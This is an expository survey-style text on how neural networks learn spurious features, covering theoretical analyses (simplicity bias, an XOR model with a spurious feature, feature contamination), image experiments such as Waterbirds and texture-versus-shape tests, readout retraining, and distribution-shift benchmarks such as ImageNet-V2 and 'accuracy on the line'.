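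The idea that spurious features in real data are the simple ones is still a hypothesis. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023) note that researchers had demonstrated simplicity bias on partly artificial data, where it is easier to say what a feature is. They offer a general definition of the bias and a proof of it for networks with one hidden layer.

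A simple cue can also mislead a much deeper network on ordinary photos. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, using the same position and colour for all images of a class. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, then scored 15.56% on unaltered test images, against 94.01% after ordinary training. A network trained on the original images scored 99.52% on the altered training images, so weights that recognise objects would have fitted the altered data almost perfectly. The ResNet-18 learned the pixel rule instead, and by the time it was 90% accurate, its weights had moved much less from their starting values than in ordinary training. The training data contained no exceptions to the pixel rule that could have corrected it later.

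### When a shortcut competes with a harder rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed the competition step by step in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Neither of these numbers predicts the label on its own. The third number is a spurious feature that matches the label with probability $1-\lambda$, so a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger correlation. The remaining numbers are noise.

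The network has one layer of neurons and a readout, and SGD trains both on fresh examples at every step. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Glasgow (2024) had proved in *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that such a network learns XOR, when the data has no spurious feature, from a number of examples that exceeds $d$ only by a factor of a power of $\log d$.

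With the spurious feature, training has three phases. In the table, $\theta$ is the size of the initial weights, and lengths omit constant factors.

| Phase | Number of steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | $\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{d}}$ | Each neuron's weight on the spurious feature takes the same sign as its readout weight |
| Ib | $\frac{1}{\eta}\log\log d$ | The spurious weights grow exponentially, until the network's answers depend on the spurious feature alone |
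| II | $\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\frac{\log d}{\log\log d}+\log\frac1\theta\right)$ | The spurious weights grow more slowly, and the XOR weights hardly grow |

In phase Ib, the XOR weights also grow exponentially, but they fall behind because at each step the spurious weights receive an additional push that is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, or 100 when there are 10,000 inputs.

In phase II, the spurious feature begins to hold back the XOR rule. The network is already confident about the majority, so those examples produce almost no gradient, and the gradient that would have taught the network XOR shrinks exponentially. The spurious weights change by approximately

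$$\Delta w_{\mathrm{sp}}\approx\eta\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}\big(1-\lambda-\psi(\bar\gamma)\big),$$

where $\psi(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\bar\gamma$ is the average size of the network's margins. They grow as long as $\psi(\bar\gamma)$ is below $1-\lambda$.

The outcome depends on how common the exceptions are. The main theorem covers maximally strong correlation ($\lambda$ far below $1/\log d$), where the share of exceptions falls to zero as $d$ grows. In this case, the margins never reach the stopping point during training. After as many steps as would be enough to learn XOR alone, the network classifies almost all majority examples correctly and almost all exceptions incorrectly.

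If $\lambda$ stays constant as $d$ grows, the margins can overshoot the stopping point, which is about 2.9 for $\lambda=0.05$. The spurious weights then shrink and suppress the XOR rule less. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough $\lambda$, some neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. But in a run with $\lambda=0.1$, the spurious feature dominated throughout. A fixed share of exceptions therefore does not by itself ensure that a network learns the core feature in a reasonable time.

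LaBonte and Muthukumar do not have a full proof for constant correlation, but they analysed an idealised single neuron and found a formula for the training time at which its XOR weight overtakes its spurious weight. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, this time is about 18 with 5% exceptions, 59 with 1% and 400 with 0.1%.

Whether the network's representation lacks the core feature thus depends on how strong the correlation is. When it is maximally strong, the neurons have hardly learned XOR, so a better readout would help little. In the simulations with more exceptions, separate groups of neurons came to encode XOR and the spurious feature, and the spurious group persisted after the network had learned XOR. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (*Complexity Matters*, 2024) had already observed such separate groups in experiments, and they argue that this separation is why retraining the readout can remove a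 network's dependence on a spurious feature. They also found that networks do not always learn the spurious feature before the core feature, which is a problem for methods that identify the exceptions from a network's early mistakes.

### Learning features that do not predict the label

In all these mechanisms, the spurious feature predicts the label in the training data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, propose a mechanism that works even when the feature does not predict the label. In their model, core features determine the label, background features vary independently of it, and the two kinds lie in separate directions of the input. A ReLU network still learns the background features along with the core features.

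This happens because of neurons that are active for one class and silent for the other. Suppose a neuron that supports the answer "cow" is active on 90% of cow photos and 10% of camel photos. The photos are half cows and half camels, and the background brightness averages 0.5 for both. Each time the neuron is active on a cow, training adds some of that photo to its weights, including the brightness, and each time it is active on a camel, training subtracts some. If activity does not depend on brightness, the average push on the brightness weight is proportional to

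$$0.5\times0.5\times(0.9-0.1)=0.2.$$

A linear neuron is active on every input, so the additions and subtractions to its background weights cancel. Zhang and colleagues proved that linear networks learn almost nothing about the background in this setting. In ReLU networks, the background weights build up even with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

The background does harm only when it changes. In the theorem's test data, the background values become negative, which lowers the neurons' sums and can make the neurons output zero. A neuron that outputs zero also passes on nothing about the core features. The paper proves that the loss becomes very small on training data but remains substantial on the shifted data. The theorem uses the hinge loss, which is high whenever the network's score is near zero, so the result does not give an error rate.

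The paper also tests training a network to imitate good representations. The teachers were large pre-trained networks such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text and which is unusually robust to new kinds of images. Each student had its teacher's architecture, started from random weights, and learned to reproduce the teacher's representation of each training image. The researchers then trained a linear probe on each network's representations and tested it on ID and OOD images. They used six teachers and eight datasets.

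The students did about as well as their teachers on ID images but much worse on OOD images. On the five datasets based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, they closed only about half the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers. They did worse still on photos from wildlife cameras and on a set of drawings and images in other styles.

Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this, because any correlations of that kind in the teacher's representation should affect teacher and student alike. But the student may also have used cues that predict the teacher's representation only on the training images. Many functions agree with the teacher on those images and differ elsewhere, and the experiment does not show that contamination led the student to one that generalizes poorly. The researchers also trained the probes on in-distribution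 data, so the probes' failure is only weak evidence that the students' representations of out-of-distribution images lacked the information.

Other evidence is more direct but mostly qualitative. In the trained image networks, neurons were active for only a few classes, and they distinguished less between classes on OOD images. When the researchers added a red border, unrelated to the label, to CIFAR-10 images, the colours in visualisations of the network's learned features changed. Nagarajan and colleagues had reported a similar failure after adding a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, regardless of class, and making it brighter in the test images. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 27%, which they attributed to geometric skew.

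If a network uses the background because it predicts the label, training on balanced data, where the background does not predict the label, should help, but it would not remove contamination. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a network trained on very diverse data still learns the background but encodes it linearly, so that the background interferes less with the core features.

### How far the proofs reach

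The theorems on skew apply to linear classifiers, and the theorems on simplicity, XOR and contamination apply to networks with one hidden layer. The evidence for deeper networks is only experimental. The proofs by Shah, Zhang and their colleagues keep the readout fixed and train only the hidden layer, so they do not describe how training sets the readout's relative weights on core and spurious features.

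A small change to the data can make a proof inapplicable. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) studies XOR with inputs drawn from a normal distribution instead of 1 and −1. Many examples then lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes, so the earlier proof, which requires a gap there, no longer applies. Results can also depend on the training algorithm. Those on statistical skew assume smooth gradient descent without the randomness of batches, but *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* reports that this randomness reduces reliance on shortcuts, especially with high learning rates and small batches.

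The XOR theorem also requires very large batches. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a run with 100 inputs and initial weights of size 0.01, for which the theorem requires about 10 billion examples per step, ignoring constants. They used 5,000 and the phases still appeared, which suggests that the mechanism is more general than the proof.

The theorem is harder to apply to a particular dataset, because its condition on $\lambda$ describes what happens as the number of inputs, $d$, grows without limit, while a real dataset has a fixed number. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so $1/\log d$ is about 8%. If 5% of the photos are exceptions, as in the cow and camel example, the share is not far below 8%, and we cannot tell from the theorem whether a network would learn the animal's shape.

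## Experiments with controlled image cues: what networks use and what they still encode

Theory can explain why a network might come to rely on a spurious feature, but finding out whether a particular trained network does takes experiments. Researchers edit images to control the cues. If changing only a photo's background changes the network's answer, the network was using the background. To find out what the network encodes, they instead train a new readout on balanced data.

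### Cat shapes with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet. CNNs are image networks that look for the same small patterns all over an image. The researchers took 160 photos of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and car. They used only images that all four networks classified correctly. They then combined objects and textures into 1,280 "cue conflict" images by style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

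People saw the same images for 300 milliseconds each, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said nothing about shape or texture. Among answers that matched the category of either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. This share, called the "shape bias", was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

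The researchers had also tried removing texture. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings, but such images look unlike anything in ImageNet, so the networks might have failed because of the unfamiliar style. The researchers intended cue conflict images to avoid this problem by looking more like natural photos.

The preference for texture depended on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every photo takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the label. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%. The correct label was among this network's top five predictions for 82.6% of ordinary photos, although its training had included none. For a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photos and tested on stylised ones, the figure was 16.4%.

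Classifying ordinary ImageNet images does not require much knowledge of shape. A network that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches were arranged, had the right label among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. On Stylized-ImageNet, a network of the same design reached only 10.0%.

### Is it really texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this reading. They argue that the texture in a cue conflict image also carries colour and pieces of contour, and that style transfer spreads it over the background as well as the object, so there is more texture than shape for a network to use. People gave their answers by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. A network may also follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without needing that cue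 in ordinary photos.

In their own experiment, they weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and 12 networks using 800 ImageNet photos. They disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting each photo into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up the object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photos to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unedited photos.

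| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, not texture. But their edits suppressed shape more than texture. By their own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a photo, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both cues would therefore probably have done worse on the shuffled photos. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, as they acknowledge.

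Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a surface covered with many small bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, while Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of a small part as local shape. Both experiments are compatible with a network that recognises objects largely from small-scale patterns, whether those are called texture or local shape.

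The suppression test is the better guide to how much accuracy a network will lose when new data lack a cue, as greyscale photos lack colour. The conflict test is the better guide when the cue is present but points to the wrong answer.

The ResNet-50 results also suggest that architecture alone does not determine how much a network relies on each cue, since the same architecture kept 28% of its accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle after basic training and 62% after modern training. Networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

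### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They first confirmed that backgrounds alone can help identify an object's class. Networks trained only on backgrounds classified roughly 40–50% of ordinary photos correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

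To test whether networks trained on whole photos use background information, the researchers compared two sets of pasted images. The new background came from another photo of the same class in one set and from a photo of a random class in the other. Both sets have cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy shows the effect of the background's class. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% with matching backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. A ResNet-50 trained only on the nine classes scored 89.9% and 75.6%. The researchers could not explain why the ImageNet network depended less on backgrounds.

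The ImageNet network scored 96.2% on the unedited photos, so pasting objects onto backgrounds of the right class had already lowered its accuracy by 14 points. Without this control, researchers would have found a 20-point drop between the originals and the random backgrounds, and might have attributed all of it to misleading backgrounds instead of only 6 points. Blank backgrounds can also confound results, because objects surrounded by solid black are rare in ordinary photos. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places its cut-out objects on black, white and noise backgrounds, which makes it possible to check whether a result depends on the type of blank background.

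The effect is much larger when someone picks the background to cause errors. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. One insect background had this effect on 52% of the non-insect objects. These figures describe the worst backgrounds in a large collection, so they are weak evidence of how often a network would fail in ordinary use.

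More accurate networks tended to extract more information from backgrounds, yet lose less accuracy when the background changed. So a network can extract more information from a spurious feature without depending on it more, presumably because it also gets better at recognising the object.

Networks can also pick up spurious features from ImageNet itself, and pasted images can't show which ones. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues note that most ImageNet photos of a tench, a kind of fish, show a fisherman holding it. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched for such features by applying principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to a network's internal activity and visualising the results. They collected images that contain a class's spurious feature but not the object into a dataset called Spurious ImageNet.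 The feature alone was enough to make a network predict the class.

This is strong evidence of reliance, because an image without the object has no core feature that could explain the answer. But Neuhaus and colleagues chose the images to show features they had already identified as harmful, so we cannot use the results to estimate how common such errors are in new photos. Their correction method, SpuFix, reduces a network's dependence on these features without retraining it, so at least some of that dependence can be removed without learning a new representation.

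### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that works much like the cow and camel example. They cut photos of birds out of their original backgrounds and pasted them onto water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background:

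| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that there are enough unusual photos to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the four groups by their shares of the training set to calculate average accuracy.

A ResNet-50 trained by ERM had an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of only 60.0%. The average was high despite this because the rare groups hardly count towards it. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training photos, so a 40% error rate in that group would lower the average by only about half a point.

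The network had classified every training photo correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but without learning a rule that worked for new exceptions. After one pass through the training data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. This resembles the two-input example of gradient descent, in which accuracy levels off long before the model stops depending on the spurious input.

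The gap also appears in unedited photos. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the researchers trained a network to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men. The network's accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group.

### Replacing only the readout

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a network that produces these results has still learned what a waterbird looks like. They trained a network on Waterbirds by ERM, froze it and replaced its readout with a new linear one. They trained the new readout on about 500 photos that the network had not seen in training, with equal numbers from each of the four groups. Because the representation has 2,048 numbers, far more than there were photos, they added a penalty that pushes most of the readout's weights to zero, and they averaged ten readouts trained on different balanced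 samples.

They did the same for CelebA and for two text tasks using the language model BERT. In MultiNLI, the task is to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious feature is the presence of words like "never". In CivilComments, the task is to detect whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Worst group, original readout | Worst group, new readout | Average, original readout | Average, new readout |
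|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On Waterbirds, the new readout did about as well on the worst group as a whole network trained on balanced backgrounds (91.9%), so nearly all of the harm from the spurious correlation was in the readout. The network could not have learned about birds from the 500 balanced photos alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on those photos, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

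The drop in average accuracy is expected, because the background helps on the training mix and the new readout largely stops using it, like the shape-only readout in the cow and camel example.

Worst-group accuracy also varied much more with training settings for the original readout than for the new one. Across eight combinations of settings on Waterbirds, it ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% for the original readout and from 88.0% to 93.1% for the new one. This may partly explain why Kirichenko and colleagues started from 74.9% when Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60.0% for the same kind of network. A low worst-group score is therefore a poor measure of how much a network has learned about the core feature.

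Another experiment supported the same conclusion without any retraining. Replacing the backgrounds of the test photos with plain grey raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7% with the original readout. Even for a network trained without any exceptions, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. The original readout evidently gave the bird some weight, but the background outweighed it. Consistent with this, the network's score for a whole photo was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

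Networks also don't seem to have a special preference for backgrounds. When the researchers had the network identify the background instead, with the bird as the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with the birds in place and 93.1% without them.

### Representation failure and readout failure

An error is a readout failure if a different readout of the permitted kind (here, linear) could correct it using the same representation, and a representation failure if no such readout could. Many networks have both kinds of failure, and retraining the readout gives a rough idea of how much each contributes.

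In the text tasks, the new readout removed only about a quarter to a third of the worst group's errors. Some of the remaining errors may come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than from the representation, since methods that train the whole network to protect the worst group did only slightly better on MultiNLI (77.7%) and no better on CivilComments (69.9%).

The success on Waterbirds may come partly from ImageNet, because the network had trained on it before it saw any of the 4,795 Waterbirds photos. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without each stage of training. The table shows worst-group accuracy with a new readout.

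| Training of the representation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset itself only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

Most of what the new readout used on Waterbirds was therefore already in the ImageNet representation, and training on the biased photos added only about four points. Without ImageNet pretraining, the network's representation was seriously deficient, though a new readout still raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to 53.9%. CelebA is better evidence that ordinary training on biased data can produce a good representation of the core feature. A new readout raised the worst-group accuracy of a network trained on CelebA alone from 39.8% to 85.0%. CelebA has about 34 times as many training photos as Waterbirds, which probably explains much of the difference.

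What a network encodes also depends on how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label. Kirichenko and colleagues used the same type of image as Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder picture. The digit was now the spurious feature, and the networks were trained from scratch. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new readout could classify the lower picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When it matched in every image, the readout could still tell a 7 from a 9 or a coat from a dress, but could not reliably tell a car from a truck.

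Even some of these successes have little to do with learning about the core feature. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the upper digits alone, without any lower pictures. A new readout on these networks could tell a 7 from a 9 with 92.5% accuracy, a coat from a dress with 92.1% and a car from a truck with 61.4%. When the correlation was perfect, the original networks clearly beat this control only on the digits (99%). A high probe score can therefore come from general-purpose patterns such as edges, which a network would learn on almost any image task.

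A new readout helps much less with texture. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet and trained a new readout on Stylized-ImageNet. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81.4% of a network trained on the stylised images throughout. So most of the difference between these two networks lies in their representations, at least as measured by a linear readout. Still, the shape bias of a network's answers can be a misleading measure of the features it has learned. A network trained on both versions of ImageNet and then again on ordinary photos had a shape bias of only 20.5%, yet it was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on pictures in other artistic styles (25.6% against 23.8%). Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that it had learned better shape features but that its readout still gave more weight to texture.

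### A new readout for a new domain

Waterbirds has the same four groups in training and testing, but in different proportions. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether a representation also remains useful in a domain missing from training. They used datasets with several domains, such as photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained a ResNet-50 by ERM on all domains but one and froze it. Then they trained a new linear readout on labelled images from every domain, including the omitted one, and tested it on other images from the omitted domain.

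They call this "cheating" because a developer would not normally have labelled data from the new domain. The new readout was about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best existing methods. Its accuracy was usually close to that of a whole network trained on all the domains, though in a few domains it was about 5 points lower. The same method did not work reliably on a network that had only been pre-trained, so ERM on the other domains had taught the network something useful in the new domain.

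Zhao and colleagues gave an example in which no single readout could work in both domains. That problem is unlikely to be serious here, because Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted one readout to all the domains together.

Finding a good readout without labels from the new domain is much harder. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a method that adjusts the representation in each training domain so that all the domains have the same average and pattern of variation, then fits one readout to all of them. For a new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' adjustments. On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four styles, this raised accuracy by about 3 points over an ordinary readout in every domain. In one domain of another collection, it lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 62.5%. So even when a representation contains the information needed for a new domain, a developer may have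 no way to know which readout will work there.

### Decodable information and planted cues

A successful new readout shows that the information was available, not that the original network used it. Replacing the readout corrected many answers on Waterbirds, but it required balanced data, so someone had to suspect already that the background was the problem. It also required photos the network had not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced photos from the training set instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 88.3% to 80.7%. The network had already fitted the rare training photos, so it represented them differently from new photos of the same kind.

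The information may also not correspond to the labelled concept. Rosenfeld and colleagues caution that a representation can be sufficient for a task without containing features a person would recognise. A readout that separates waterbirds from landbirds might use beak shape, plumage or some pattern that happens to differ between the species in the collection. Balancing the groups rules out the background as an explanation, but not other spurious features that nobody balanced.

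Planted cues may also be stronger than natural ones. Waterbirds has only four kinds of scenery and a 95% match between bird and background. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, its worst group scored 37 points below the average. In Xiao and colleagues' study, random backgrounds lowered an ImageNet network's accuracy by 6 points. The first figure concerns the worst group and the second a whole test set, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Waterbirds exaggerates how much a typical network depends on backgrounds.

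Planted cues may be easier to remove as well. A pasted bird looks the same on a lake as in a forest, which may be why the network's scores for the bird and the background added up. In a real photo, the setting also affects the light on the bird, its posture and how much of it is visible. If a network encodes the bird and the setting together, a new linear readout may not separate them. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network less dependent on backgrounds by training a new readout on pasted images. The share of random-background images that it assigned to the background's class fell only from 14.8% to 11.2%.

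## New test sets for old tasks: how accuracy changes with the data

Researchers can also test existing networks on newly collected images while keeping the task and the classes the same. The measured accuracy is closer to what a user might experience than the results of tests with a planted cue, but a drop is harder to explain because many things about the images may have changed at once. Most of these studies also record only the networks' answers, which are not enough to distinguish a representation failure from a readout failure.

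### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took the new CIFAR-10 images from the same larger collection as the originals, and two of the researchers labelled them, a job that paid students had done the first time. The new ImageNet images came from Flickr, like the originals, and dated from a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at grids of 48 candidate images and selected the ones that showed a given class. The new CIFAR-10 set has 2,000 images, and the new ImageNet set, now known as ImageNet-V2, has 10,000.

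Every model was less accurate on the new images.

| Test set | Model | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet, the best network tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
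| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Yet the models' ranking changed little. The best CIFAR-10 network stayed first, and among the eight ImageNet models in the paper's summary, the biggest change was one model's rise from fourth place to first.

Chance cannot explain the drop, since with 10,000 images, random sampling would rarely move a score by more than a point. Overfitting to the old test sets was a more serious suspect. For almost ten years, researchers had chosen their models' settings by looking at scores on the same images, which can raise those scores without making the models any better. Newer models are the product of more such tuning, so they should have lost the most. In fact, the more accurate models tended to lose less. The scores, in percent, are close to these two lines:

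$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}}=1.69\,a_{\text{old}}-72.7,\qquad \text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}}=1.11\,a_{\text{old}}-20.2 .$$

Each additional point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 additional points on the new one. Recht and colleagues note that this pattern does not rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

The remaining possible cause is the selection of images. To measure its effect, the researchers built three versions of the ImageNet test set from the same candidate images from Flickr. The versions differ in selection frequency, the share of workers who selected an image as an example of its class.

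| How the researchers chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three test sets, so a detail of the cleaning process that few users of a benchmark would ask about changed accuracy by 14 points. Accuracy varied by about as much across the convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and models of similar accuracy.

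The drop on the matched version is suspiciously large, because the original images had an average frequency of only 0.71 and should have been at least as hard. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of it to measurement error. With only about ten workers per image, a measured frequency is noisy. The Flickr candidates were generally poorer examples of their classes than the images already in ImageNet, so a candidate measured at 0.7 was more likely to have a true frequency of 0.6 than 0.8. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Accuracy fell mostly because the matching had let in harder images, and less because of a subtle difference between two equally good samples.

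The new images may not be harder for people. In a small test on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people were, on average, about equally accurate on old and new images that were especially difficult for the models. Accuracy can also drop for reasons other than spurious features. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva removed every correlation they could think of between the interpretable factors in a dataset, and classifiers still did worse out of distribution than in distribution.

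### ObjectNet and WILDS

ObjectNet deliberately changed much of what ImageNet-V2 tried to keep the same. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes and assigned the backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Photographs that people take for their own purposes tend to show objects upright and in their usual places. A network can rely on these patterns, and a test set made of such photographs won't reveal that it does.

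WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, collects distribution shifts that arise in applications. In its satellite dataset, the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the network is least accurate. Another dataset contains photos from automatic wildlife cameras. Its test photos come from cameras that supplied no training photos and differ in angle, lighting and background. In a third, Camelyon17, the network must detect whether small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients contain tumour. The test patches come from a hospital that stains and scans its slides differently from the hospitals in the training set.

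### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked whether the regular pattern on the rebuilt test sets extends to shifts like these. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train many models on data from one source, varying the architecture, settings, random seed and amount of training data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on ID test data and on OOD test data.
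3. Plot the two accuracies against each other, with one dot for each model.

They trained more than 3,000 models and ran 100,000 evaluations. Before plotting, they converted each accuracy to a probit, the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area under the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original ImageNet images to 67.0% on the new ones, which is a drop from 0.78 to 0.44 probits, or 0.34. The conversion stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

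On CIFAR-10, the best network lost 2.9 percentage points and random features lost 12.5, but each lost 0.45 probits. All seven CIFAR-10 models in the summary by Recht and colleagues lost between 0.42 and 0.47 probits, so the better models look far more robust mostly because the losses are measured in percentage points.

After the conversion, the dots formed nearly straight lines for many pairs of datasets. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

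| Trained on | Tested on | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images drawn from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, after ImageNet pretraining | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

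Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as recent networks. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data moved it only along the line. The domain adaptation bound only limits how far the two accuracies can differ, so it doesn't predict this pattern.

A high R² means that a developer can predict a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, after fitting the line to other models. The drop can still be large. On ImageNet-V2, the fit is nearly perfect, but models lose 11 to 14 points.

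Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a single difficulty and each network a single skill $s$, and a network's chance of being right depends only on the difference between them. If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and if the chance of being right is the share of a standard normal curve below that difference, then

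$$\text{probit of accuracy}=\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}} .$$

This is a straight-line function of skill for every test set, so the probits for any two test sets also lie on a straight line. If the new images are harder on average but vary equally in difficulty, every network loses the same number of probits, which is close to what happened on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues offer this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that a more skilled network is more likely to classify every image correctly. A spurious feature can break that assumption, because a network that has learned a stronger association between grass and cows will do worse on a cow on sand.

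### Effective robustness

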